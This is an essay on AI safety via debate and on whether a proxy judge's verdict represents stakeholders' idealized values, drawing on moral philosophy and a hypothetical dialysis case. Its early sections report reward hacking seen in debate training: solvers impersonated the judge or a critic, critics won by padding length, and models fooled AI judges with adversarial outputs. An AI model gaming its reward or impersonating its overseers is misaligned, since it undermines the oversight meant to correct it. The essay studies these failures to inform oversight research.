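# Proxy Judges and Whose Idealized Values an AI Debate Verdict Represents

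## How an AI debate reaches a verdict, and whose values are at stake

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge decides which gave the better answer, and developers use that decision to train the systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It relies on the hypothesis that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone might still pick the honest side.

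Researchers have mostly tried debate on questions with a right answer, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Ethical questions are harder to classify this way, because the judge's own values help to settle them. The judge is usually a hired stranger or another AI model, and seldom a *stakeholder*, meaning anyone whose interests the decision affects. A *proxy judge* decides for stakeholders but is not one of them and was not chosen by them. Whether a proxy judge's verdict can represent stakeholders' values depends first on how the verdict is reached.

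### The game and its reward

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. This decision is the *debate verdict*. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater wins only if the other loses. The judge may simply be told to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.

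Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge favors Bali at first because it sounds warmer, until Alaska's advocate objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, without the debaters listing every point for and against each place. If both debaters are skilled, each has picked the line of argument most likely to hold up, so one short exchange is evidence about how all the other possible exchanges would have gone.

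A formal version brings out how much depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues replace the human with a function $H$, which takes the question $q$ and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. Take a debate of three statements, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in which the yes side speaks first and last. With best play on both sides it comes out yes exactly when

$$\exists a\; \forall b\; \exists c : \quad H(q, a, b, c) = \text{yes}.$$

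In words, the yes side has an opening statement such that, whatever the no side replies, the yes side has a closing statement that makes $H$ return yes. Longer debates add more turns in the same pattern. Such debates can provably settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of computational problems, with a judge who makes only quick checks. But the proof relies on choosing a judge to suit the problem. For a game of Go, $H$ checks the rules and counts the score. For an ethical question, nobody knows which $H$ to choose, and two careful, sincere people may judge so differently that perfect play leads to a different answer for each.

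Developers use verdicts to train models through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model to act as both a solver, which answers a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the answer is wrong. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model assigns the rewards. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that did not change during training. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each exchange and rewarded each side with its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results, not to set rewards.

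So the reward tracked what this particular judge found convincing. In comparison runs with no critic, the solver increasingly produced whatever the judge would accept. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and accuracy fell while reward rose. Adding the critic largely prevented this, and accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed near its peak. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic's critiques grew longer and longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues also instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, but after training those critics nitpicked just as much as critics instructed to attack.

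After training, the system can state its answer without holding a debate, as Irving and colleagues point out, so a stakeholder sees only the answer and not the person whose verdicts shaped it. Even during training, humans may judge few of the debates because their time is expensive. The 2018 proposal included training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

Recent work often goes further and starts with an AI judge that has no human verdicts to predict. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested weaker models' verdicts as reward labels on code and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the labels in three of five debater-judge pairings. They write that it is still a hypothesis that the gain carries over to questions without a checkable answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their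 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that people and models responded differently to debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while weaker AI judges saw no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes got worse.

An AI judge is a doubtful substitute for a human one even on matters of fact, and more doubtful on subjective questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 study of debate on subjective questions, warns that an AI judge probably cannot fully reproduce human judgment where prior beliefs weigh heavily. Training against an AI judge also causes problems when no answer key exists. Outside debate, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that earned high scores from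 a strong AI judge by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also did well on a popular public benchmark. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, but they expect that without an objective answer, it may be much harder for an AI judge to tell plausible or flattering arguments from sound ones.

### What an ethical verdict is meant to approximate

If an ethical question has no answer key, a debate needs another standard of success. The best-known candidate is the judge's own improved judgment. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue that people give unreliable answers about what is better or worse because they have cognitive and ethical biases, lack relevant knowledge and can think only so hard for so long. They then imagine a person who has had these biases pointed out in a way that helps avoid them, and who has all the knowledge in the world and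 unlimited time to think. Alignment could then mean “the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed”. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, still draws on the essay for its list of open research problems.

A person's *idealized values* are what that person would value with all the relevant information, no errors of reasoning and enough reflection. Debate is supposed to move a judge partway toward these values without much time or effort. One debater supplies a fact the judge lacked, the other points out a prejudice in how the judge interpreted it, and together they do thinking the judge has no time to do.

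It is an open question whether this works. Irving and Askell stress that the debaters are trained only to win, and that only the judge's reactions give them an incentive to be truthful. Debates may become fairer if judges drop their biases when they see them, but worse if judges like hearing those biases confirmed. The 2018 proposal had already raised the possibility that people will hold on to mistaken moral sentiments, even if debate works well for telling a cat from a dog in a picture. Irving and Askell's more basic reservation is that real people may not have consistent values for reflection to uncover, and they urge caution about the notion of an idealized answer.

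Their definition also concerns one person at a time. They focus mainly on aligning AI to an individual's values because that problem is already hard enough, not because they think the group case is unimportant. They expect individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good even after idealization. Some correct answers may also be local. For example, how much money a person ought to return to someone who trusted them with it can differ between communities. The definition can therefore give as many answers to an ethical question as there are people to idealize, and a debate before a single judge approximates one of them at best.

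Philosophers have long used two kinds of idealized judge. An *ideal advisor* is a version of a particular person who is fully informed and makes no errors in reasoning. What the advisor would want for the actual person determines what is good for that person. An *ideal observer* is an imagined judge who is fully informed, impartial and nobody in particular. Kawall explains that, on ideal observer theories, an action is right because an ideal observer would approve of it, and is not already right independently of that approval. The judge in an ethical debate fits neither type neatly, because idealization starts from a particular person, as with an advisor, but the verdict concerns what should happen to other people.

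The most detailed argument for relying on debate avoids this difficulty by excluding questions that involve value judgments. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) outline a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. They limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. They call this setting low-stakes partly because they expect less systematic human bias there.

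Their treatment of judges shows why the exclusion matters. In the sketch, a simulated human judge decides the debates, and the simulation could be based on an average or a sample of several people's judgments. Random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, so Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic error and ask for evidence that human judgment stays close enough to reality. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a later post from the same institute, discusses ways to strengthen the debate protocol against such errors. Comparing judgments with reality is reasonable for questions about AI research. But a judge who cares more about saving lives than about equal chances, and would still do so after years of reflection, has made no mistake that these methods could detect, even though the people affected by the decision may hold the opposite priority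 just as steadily.

### Two errors in one verdict

Some bookkeeping helps to keep a judge's mistakes apart from a judge's differences with other people. Suppose that for a given question there is a *target verdict*, the one that the stakeholders' idealized values would support once some stated rule had combined them. Then:

debate verdict − target verdict = (debate verdict − judge's idealized verdict) + (judge's idealized verdict − target verdict)

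The *idealization error* is the gap between the debate verdict and what the same judge would conclude under ideal conditions. The *representation error* is the gap between that idealized verdict and the target. By arithmetic, the two errors add up to the total gap between the debate verdict and the target, since the judge's idealized verdict cancels out. This equation helps in thinking about the errors but can't measure them, because nobody can observe an idealized verdict directly. It also assumes that a single target exists, which is open to dispute.

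In a hypothetical case, a hospital network has more kidney patients than dialysis places and asks an AI system how far to favor patients with more expected years of life. The answer is a number from 0, which means ignoring expected years, to 100, which means deciding by them alone. Each debater opens with a number and defends it. If the judge could be talked out of that number, the debater loses to a rival with a better one, so well-trained debaters should settle on the number that this judge will stick with.

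The judge is a healthy thirty-year-old contractor, and the debate verdict is 70. With full information and time to reflect, the contractor would choose 60 instead, after learning, for example, how unreliable estimates of remaining life are for individual patients. The stakeholders are patients of all ages, their families and clinic staff. Their idealized values, combined by whatever rule the network has announced, support 35, because many of them would still care a good deal about equal chances after the same reflection.

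| Case | Debate verdict | Idealization error | Representation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | 70 | +10 | +25 | +35 |
| The same judge after a perfect debate | 60 | 0 | +25 | +25 |
| A debate that sways the judge the other way | 50 | −10 | +25 | +15 |

The network could pay for stronger debaters, longer exchanges or tighter rules against misleading tactics. If these all worked perfectly, the verdict would fall from 70 to 60 and the total error from 35 points to 25. Better debate can't remove the remaining 25 points, because they are the difference between what this judge and the stakeholders would each conclude on reflection.

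Suppose the original verdict had been 50, perhaps because one debater told a moving story about a grandmother who lost her place and the contractor gave it more weight than careful thought would support. This mistake happens to move the verdict toward the stakeholders' target, so the total error is only 15. If better debate leads the contractor to give the story its proper weight, the verdict rises to 60 and the error grows to 25.

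This can happen whenever the two errors point in opposite directions. Removing the idealization error then brings the verdict closer to the target only if that error was more than twice the size of the representation error. With the numbers above, the debate verdict would have had to start below 10. This is not an argument for bad debates, because a network cannot ensure that its judge's mistakes go in the helpful direction, and debaters who train to win will exploit a judge's weaknesses in whichever direction helps them win.

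Replacing the contractor with an AI model would not obviously help. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested leading language models on dilemmas about allocating kidneys and found that they diverged from human moral judgment. A model acting as judge would replace the 60 with another number that might be no closer to 35. Delay would not solve the problem either. Irving and Askell suggest that when a question depends on disagreement between people, an AI system can often take no action or hand the matter over for further human deliberation. But a dialysis place that comes free this week goes to somebody this week, so postponing the decision leaves the old allocation rule in force.

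A developer who watched only the debates would not notice that the verdict had moved away from the stakeholders. As the verdict rises from 50 to 60, it becomes better informed and harder to overturn with further argument, and any test that compares the contractor with the same contractor after longer thought will show an improvement. To detect the shift, the developer would need information about the people on the waiting list.

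## Would fully informed judges agree?

A developer could do without that information if the contractor and everyone on the waiting list would settle on the same number, given full information and enough time to reflect. The representation error would then be zero for any judge, and the developer would only need to improve the debate. *Convergence* is the claim that different people's values would become the same under idealization. Present disagreement is weak evidence against convergence, since nobody is fully informed or free of errors. Philosophers have argued about convergence since the 1950s, often because their theories of right and wrong depended on it.

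### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth designed his 1952 version of ideal observer theory to give one answer for everybody. In his version, an act is right only if any ideal observer would approve of it, so which acts count as right depends on what makes an observer ideal. An online summary of the theory from the Swiss university EPFL lists six traits.

The observer knows every nonmoral fact, which in the dialysis case includes each patient's age and prognosis and the results of every possible allocation. Firth left out moral facts because it would be circular to define "right" as whatever someone who already knows what is right would approve. *Ideal observer theory*, an encyclopedia article, adds that the knowledge need not be unlimited, since judging a theft on Earth doesn't require knowing the geology of another solar system. The observer is also omnipercipient, meaning able to imagine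 all of these facts vividly. This is a separate requirement because someone can know that a patient spends twelve hours a week attached to a machine and still have no sense of what those hours are like.

The observer is disinterested, meaning it has no personal stake and no favorite among the people concerned. It is also dispassionate, so it feels no emotions such as anger or jealousy toward them, and consistent, so it reacts the same way to relevantly similar cases. In all other respects the observer is normal, so its reactions are recognizably human.

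A hired judge fits this list better than one might expect. The contractor has no kidney disease and knows nobody on the waiting list, whereas every patient has a stake that is hard to set aside. A debate can also supply missing facts and, if the debaters describe things well, some of the vividness. If Firth's six traits were enough to determine a single reaction, hiring a stranger would be sensible.

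Richard Brandt, who developed a related theory, objected that observers with all of these traits might still react differently. Two observers considering the dialysis ward could both know every fact and picture it clearly, have no favorite, stay calm, and treat like cases alike. Yet one might care more about lost years and the other about unequal chances. Requiring them to be otherwise normal doesn't settle the disagreement, because both concerns are normal.

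Firth's analysis leaves two ways to answer. One is to accept that ideal observers disagree and read "any ideal observer" as "every ideal observer". If some would approve of setting the number at 60 and others would not, it is false that every ideal observer would approve of 60, and the same goes for 35. The moral truth is then the same for everybody, but it doesn't include an answer to this question. The other way is to add traits to the definition of an ideal observer until the observers agree. Each new trait would need some justification besides the agreement it produces, because otherwise choosing the traits would amount to choosing the answer in advance.

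*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on the question of moral disagreement. If moral truth depends on someone's state of mind, it is often hard to explain how people can really disagree, since each person might only be reporting a feeling. On Firth's theory, people who disagree about whether an act is right are making opposed claims about the same observers. This explains what they are arguing about, but it does not show that the observers would agree.

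### Advice for one person

Peter Railton's 1986 theory of what is good for a person relies on an ideal advisor and does not aim at a common answer. The advisor may recommend something other than what the advisor would do. Michael Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) explains the difference with a man who wants chocolate but would get more pleasure in the long run from an apple. His ideal counterpart would eat the apple. But if the actual man could resist the chocolate only through a painful effort of self-control, and the pain would outweigh the extra pleasure from the apple, a counterpart who cared about the man's pleasure would not advise him to choose the apple.

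Railton also held that a person's good must connect with what that person could find attractive. In a passage quoted in David Sobel's *How to be a Subjectivist* (2017), Railton rejects as “intolerably alienated” any view on which something could be good for people yet not appeal to them at all, even when they were rational and aware. One person's advisor therefore has no authority over another person's good. If one patient's advisor recommends a risky transplant and another's recommends staying on dialysis, the advisors do not disagree, because each is advising a different person.

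Railton proposed a separate, impartial standard for moral rightness. Roughly, an act is right if people would rationally approve of it when they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. In the dialysis case, each patient's own advisor would establish what is good for that patient, and an impartial weighing would then settle the allocation. This procedure does not use the contractor's idealized 60.

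The contractor could still do the weighing, but the instructions would have to change so that the network looks for the answer that serves all of these people when each counts the same, rather than the answer the judge finds better. The judge's own outlook could still affect the result, because counting people equally could mean adding up the years each stands to gain or giving each the same chance.

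### Do rational desires converge?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith gives a well-known argument that fully rational people would want the same things. The argument relies on a distinction between motivating and normative reasons, which Hubin sets out in *Converging on values* (1999). Motivating reasons come from an agent's actual desires, while normative reasons, which justify an action, depend on what a fully rational agent would want the actual agent to do. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), Sobel reads Smith as claiming that normative reasons exist only if the desires of all fully rational agents would converge, and that there are grounds for some confidence that they would.

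A fully rational agent, in Smith's sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly and making no mistakes about how to achieve their ends. The agent must also be free of depression and apathy, and must care whether their desires form a coherent and justified whole. These conditions don't include any particular desire. This makes the claim that such agents would converge interesting, because convergence would be guaranteed if people had to reach a particular conclusion to count as rational.

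Convergence can mean wanting the same outcome or wanting the same kind of thing. In Sobel's example, two people who each want the larger slice of a cake want the same kind of thing but different outcomes, whereas they would want the same outcome if they agreed on which of them should have it. Smith meant sameness in kind, so rational agents who all wanted nothing but their own pleasure would count as having converged. A proxy judge needs agreement about outcomes, because two patients who each want the last dialysis place have desires of the same kind, yet neither could be trusted to decide for the other.

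Whether people agree also depends on how loosely one describes what they want. Sobel points out that two people may both want to listen to music, while only one wants to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud. With a loose enough description, people will always agree on something, but it need not be moral agreement. The contractor and the patients presumably all want a fair allocation, but they disagree about a number.

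Tastes look like an easy counterexample, since nobody expects reflection to make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith replied that a person's preferences are part of his circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar if he preferred wine. Sobel grants that this handles tastes but not ideals, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, which makes his dislike a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be.

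Rational agents would fully converge only if they agreed on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also shared the ideals. These include personal ideals that their holders don't expect anyone else to adopt, such as wanting to dress fashionably even at times when one has lost the desire to. The contractor and the patients in the dialysis dispute could easily disagree about which preferences are ideals. The contractor might treat the patients' attachment to equal chances as a taste, to be satisfied when little has to be given up for it. The patients might treat it as an ideal, because they think equal chances would still matter even if they stopped caring about them.

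Smith had two main arguments that reasons require convergence. He thought that without it, people who argue about reasons would be talking past each other, because each would be talking about reasons relative to themselves. He also thought that a desire someone merely happens to have is too arbitrary to justify anything. Sobel answers the first argument by saying that two people can argue about what a third has reason to do, because there is a fact about what she would want after proper deliberation, just as there is a fact about what red wine does to the body. To the second, he replies that a liking for chocolate ice cream over vanilla is arbitrary but still a reason to choose chocolate. He adds that on Smith's view, if people failed to converge, they would have no reason even to avoid pain, which he finds hard to take seriously.

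Smith's reason for expecting convergence bears more directly on debate, because he appealed to the record of moral argument. He noted that argument tends to bring people to agree, and that some disputes that once looked entrenched have ended. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. Sobel suggests less flattering explanations. Much of the argument that produced consensus contained errors of fact or logic, and some of it was aimed at people who were in no position to object or who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Some speakers persuaded for reasons unrelated to the quality of their case. Smith would need a series of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree for good reasons. Even that would not establish his full claim, which covers every possible rational agent. It has to cover possible agents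 because, as Sobel remarks, people could otherwise make themselves right by killing dissenters.

Smith also sympathized with Derek Parfit's hope that secular ethics, which is still young, may yet reach agreement. Sobel points out that this hope undermines the historical evidence, because much past agreement relied on religious authority, which fully informed reasoners might not accept.

A developer whose judges nearly all came to the same answer would have to consider that the verdicts might reflect only what the judges like, as with the long critiques in Google DeepMind's early runs. Sobel also doubts that better thinking would remove immoral desires, since immorality seems mean and selfish but not necessarily incoherent.

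Thirty years after his book, Smith concedes that its argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each tries to bring general principles and particular moral judgments into balance, considers the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who wants principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We could say which of them reasoned from bad premises only if we already knew what is desirable, which convergence was supposed to establish. Shinger and Shcanlon could therefore reach different verdicts on the same ethical debate between perfect debaters, and nobody could show that either verdict was a mistake.

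Smith now defends a narrower convergence with a different argument. Some kinds of thing have a standard for being good of their kind. A good parasite, for example, lives successfully off its host. Agents act on their beliefs to satisfy their desires, so better agents do this more skillfully and reliably. But even a capable agent can fail if its later desires conflict with its earlier ones, or if other agents interfere. Its success would be more secure if all agents wanted everyone to be able to learn about the world and realize their desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone doing so. Smith concludes that every ideal agent has these two desires, whatever else it wants.

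A skeptic will resist the step from "agents would succeed more reliably if they all had these desires" to "an agent who lacks them is open to criticism". Smith defers the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. Even if he is right, the contractor and the patients would share only a wish that everyone be helped, but the clinic has more patients than places. Smith requires the two desires to be suitably strong and asks each ideal agent to balance them when they conflict. He does not show that every ideal agent would strike the same balance, or choose the same patient when only one can have the place.

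### Why improve a judge at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005) when he asked why anyone should care what an improved version of a person would want. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries before relying on it, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and fresh batteries would serve no purpose. Ideal advisor theories hold that wanting something is what makes it good, and Enoch saw no reason, on that view, to improve the person who wants it. If there is a reason, it is presumably that what is good does not depend on what the person wants.

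Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes this as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that a person's good depends on that person's desires. Actual desires are the natural ones to use, but they give bad results, as when a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Idealized desires do better, but Enoch thought the only good reasons for preferring them assume that some things are good independently of desire. Giving the right answers is not enough, since one could construct many theories that do so. Enoch made an exception for philosophers who openly offer their theories as revisions of how people ordinarily think about value.

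Sobel answers that idealization does aim at existing facts, but these are facts about what the options would be like. Someone testing which flavor of ice cream a person likes best might cleanse the person's palate between flavors, make sure the person is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester doesn't need to know which flavor should win to do any of this. These steps give the taster an accurate impression of each flavor, or what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast". A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is.

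Sobel admits that desire-based accounts are more contentious outside matters of taste, and he says that his justification for idealizing weakens to the extent that the idealization can't forecast accurately. He and others have questioned whether anyone could accurately imagine every life open to them, and imagining other people's lives may be harder still. In his 2017 paper, Sobel adds that idealization must not assume that some things are worthier of desire than others. Correcting a judge's false belief about survival rates meets this condition, but instructing the judge to ignore patients' ages doesn't, because it settles part of the moral question in advance.

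For a proxy judge, it matters a great deal whether better debate corrects mistakes about a shared standard or clarifies each judge's own values. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and reflection reliably leads people toward them, then a well-informed stranger's verdict can be as good evidence of those facts as a patient's. It might even be better, because the stranger has no stake. In that case, the contractor's 60 and the patients' 35 can't both be correct, so at least one side is still mistaken.

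If idealized attitudes make things valuable, the two numbers might both be free of error, and it matters whose attitudes they are. A stranger's verdict is then evidence about what patients value only to the extent that the stranger resembles them. Sobel mentions, in a different context, that visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good because they expect the locals to know the area and to be similar to them in relevant ways. A well-informed local with quite different tastes would still be a poor guide.

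Independent moral facts do not guarantee convergence, though. Smith acknowledges that a person can believe in them without believing that ideal reasoners would all agree about them. Two careful judges might then disagree, and no amount of debate would reveal which one was wrong. Convergence is also possible without independent moral facts. Sobel describes some Kantian philosophers as holding that value comes from attitudes, but that the idealized attitudes of all possible agents would converge on reasons to be moral. A stranger could represent everyone in that case too. So a developer with good reason to expect convergence can use a proxy judge without first settling where value comes from.

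Many practical questions also combine two kinds of value. Sobel thinks attitudes are a plausible basis for what is good for a particular person but not for what morality requires. How bad it would be for a patient to lose a dialysis place depends heavily on that patient's own attitudes, but a stranger might have more to contribute on whether a fair clinic may consider age. The contractor answers both questions with a single number.

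### One person, several ideal selves

The arithmetic of the two errors assumed that the contractor has one idealized verdict, which may not be true. Human values are a mix of wants, principles and habits, some of them in conflict, rather than a list that one could copy out and combine with better information. There may be several reasonable ways to make them coherent.

Even the order in which someone learns things could matter. Suppose the contractor studies survival statistics and then spends a month on a dialysis ward, or does the two in reverse order. The information is the same either way, but a contractor who starts with the statistics may see the ward as a set of sad exceptions to a sound policy, while one who starts with the ward may see the statistics as leaving out what matters. Each will approve of how they reached their view. If values don't exist independently of attitudes, neither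 can check that view against anything else.

Letting the contractor choose how to reflect does not solve the problem, because the contractor's present preferences about how to reflect may conflict with one another and may be as poorly informed as any others. Asking what an idealized contractor would choose is circular, because it requires already having chosen an idealization. People's satisfaction with a procedure afterward is not enough to justify it, since successful brainwashing would also leave them satisfied.

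Suppose three ways of reflecting would lead the contractor to 52, 60 and 71. The debate verdict is still 70 and the stakeholders' target is still 35.

| How the contractor reflects | Idealized verdict | Idealization error | Representation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward first, then statistics | 52 | +18 | +17 | +35 |
| Both together | 60 | +10 | +25 | +35 |
| Statistics first, then ward | 71 | −1 | +36 | +35 |

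The total error stays at 35 because neither the debate verdict nor the target has changed, but its sources differ between rows. In the top row, about half of it comes from the judge's own shortcomings, and better debate could remove that half. In the bottom row, the debate has worked almost perfectly, and the problem is who judged it. If the patients' values also depend on how they reflect, the target becomes a range. A debate is one more way of reflecting, in which the debaters choose what the judge hears first because they want to win.

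One response is to let the ideal versions of a person vote, but the outcome then depends on the voting rule. Suppose there are seven ideal contractors. Three rank 71 first, 60 second and 52 last. Two rank 52 first, 60 second and 71 last. The other two rank 60 first, 52 second and 71 last. If each casts one vote, 71 wins with three votes. If each gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, 60 wins with nine points and the other numbers get six each. An actual person could hardly work out the result of a realistic vote of this sort, and might not feel inclined to accept it, especially if the ideal versions backed the winner for incompatible reasons.

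Another response is to favor the ideal version closest to the person as they are now. But several might be equally close, and it's odd to idealize people because they are ignorant and confused and then favor the version that changed least. A third option is to let the actual person decide which ideal version to trust. The chosen version would act like a trustee, using its own judgment on the person's behalf instead of following their present wishes. People already do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because they dislike who they would become in it. Giving a flawed person the final say can be defended on the grounds that every candidate is already fully informed and coherent, so the person can't choose one that reasons badly.

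Choosing freely among ideal selves is attractive when people are deciding how to live their own lives, but much less so for a proxy judge. If the contractor's choice determines whether the answer is 52 or 71, patients will gain or lose dialysis places because of a stranger's decision about what sort of person to be.

A more elaborate version of the vote is a parliament made up of simulated versions of one person. A powerful computer would simulate many versions, starting from different points in life and developing along different paths, and some of them would take seats, where they could vote and make trades. The idea comes up in discussions of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The parliament is weak as a definition of what is good for someone because somebody has to choose its members, and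 if most of the possible paths would drive the person mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. No member would have lived all the lives under discussion, either. But most people would probably still learn something about their own values from how such a parliament voted.

Developers could try a crude version of this with an AI judge by holding several debates on the same question, introducing the same facts in a different order each time, and seeing how much the verdicts vary. If they vary widely, the judge may have no stable verdict for debate to approximate. Rerunning a judge on a single exchange, as Google DeepMind did, shows only how much its verdicts vary by chance.

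### Where a proxy could still be trusted

A proxy judge only needs people who would agree on the question at hand. The contractor's ideal selves differ over how much weight to give expected years of life, but all of them might reject a rule that gave dialysis places to the hospital's biggest donors. If the patients would reject it on reflection too, the contractor can safely rule it out on their behalf. Ruling out options requires much less agreement than choosing the best one.

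Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar division for AI training. They want developers to set a floor that no one's preferences can override. An AI should be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, they leave room for different values. In education, for instance, they accept that people may reasonably disagree about whether to judge advice by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They say the floor reflects what people want from AI when they think about it. Users say they value honesty, but they reward a model for agreeing with them.

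That is good evidence that people's reactions in the moment differ from their considered views, but weaker evidence that people everywhere would accept the same floor after full reflection. Kazeev and Phan expect their floor to exclude many preferences that people hold, and they measure its parts against outside standards instead of counting who agrees. Still, the division suggests which parts of the dialysis debate are safer to give to a stranger. The contractor could judge whether a debater invented a survival figure or hid its uncertainty, but it is less safe to let the contractor decide how much the years of survival should count.

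It is hard to know in advance which questions people would agree on. A judge's confidence doesn't help, since Shinger and Shcanlon are both confident. The best evidence would be people from very different starting points reaching the same answer because of accurate information and sound argument, which is the kind of evidence Sobel demanded of Smith. They would also have to agree in as much detail as the decision requires. If patients, families, clinic staff and outsiders all concluded that nobody should lose a dialysis place for missing one appointment, the network could let the contractor apply that rule. But if they agreed only that the allocation should be fair, the network would still have no reason to treat the contractor's 60 as theirs.

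## Can one person judge on behalf of another?

The contractor's 60 reflects the contractor's own values, so the network might instead ask the contractor to put that view aside and work out what the patients would conclude. People regularly do this for each other, such as when they buy a present or choose a nursing home for a parent, and they often get it wrong. Several philosophers doubt that anyone could do it perfectly even for themselves. Researchers have measured how often relatives guess correctly when they have to decide for patients who can't.

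### Knowing a life from the inside

More information often improves what people want. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants the liquid in a glass after learning that it is poison. In another example, someone wants to see a man hanged until learning that the man is the defense attorney and not the accused. A stranger could correct either mistake by telling the person one fact.

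Other gaps are harder to fill. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that a person can know all about two movies and still not know what effect each would have on her until she has watched them. The same is presumably true of ten years on dialysis. If a patient's good is whatever she would want with full information, that information has to include what it would be like to live each of her possible lives.

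Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that a single mind may be unable to hold full information about the lives a person could lead and weigh it fairly. His reasons were that nobody can evaluate certain lives without having lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

Suppose an advisor lives a patient's possible lives one after another and remembers each. The advisor still won't find out what the second life is like for a person who has lived only that one, because memories of the first life affect how the second one feels. If twenty years of hiking in good health come first, the years on dialysis will feel like one long loss. If dialysis comes first, good health will feel like a release, which is not how it feels to someone who has never been ill.

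It might help if the advisor lost all memory of the first life before starting the second, and got every memory back at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay about using idealized values to guide AI, explains why Sobel thought this would fail too. Suddenly remembering a life alongside many others may be very unlike living it. A weekly card game that meant a great deal to the patient could look trivial to the advisor. The process might also drive the advisor insane. Even if the advisor is defined as sane, anyone who could go through all this unharmed may be too unlike the patient to set a standard for the patient's life.

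Sobel also worried that an advisor who had known perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. People can react this way when they imagine their own lives after severe brain damage. They are judging how much they would lose, which is a poor measure of how good the remaining life would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, suggested in a comment on the essay that this is an extreme form of an ordinary bias. In experiments, losses typically feel 2 to 2.5 times as strong as equal gains. He thought a careful idealization would have to remove that bias anyway, because it makes people's preferences inconsistent.

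A proxy judge could make the same mistake without ever having known perfection. A healthy thirty-year-old contractor who imagines going on dialysis imagines losing good health, while a patient who has been on it for six years may be wondering whether they will live another year. The contractor could therefore undervalue a year on dialysis even if they had all the medical facts right.

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, goes further and questions whether a fully informed advisor is possible at all. She describes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" that would take in all of a person's possible lives, including how each looks to the person leading it. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains the difficulty by contrasting the choice between lives with the choice between ice cream flavors. Someone can taste licorice and then peach without their tastes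 changing. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. To appreciate each life fully, the advisor would have to become the sort of person who lives it. An advisor who could do that for both would change so completely that no independent personality would remain to prefer one to the other.

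In Shemmer's shorter statement of the problem, comparing two lives means taking up both points of view at once, but some points of view exclude each other. He thinks the argument succeeds against the usual version of the theory.

Loeb's objections were more practical. According to *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of the dispute by the writer gwern, Loeb noted that learning enough could take lifetimes and that the verdict could keep changing as more information came in. One could stop at what science knows in the person's own day, but then what is good for a patient would depend on the date, which Loeb found implausible.

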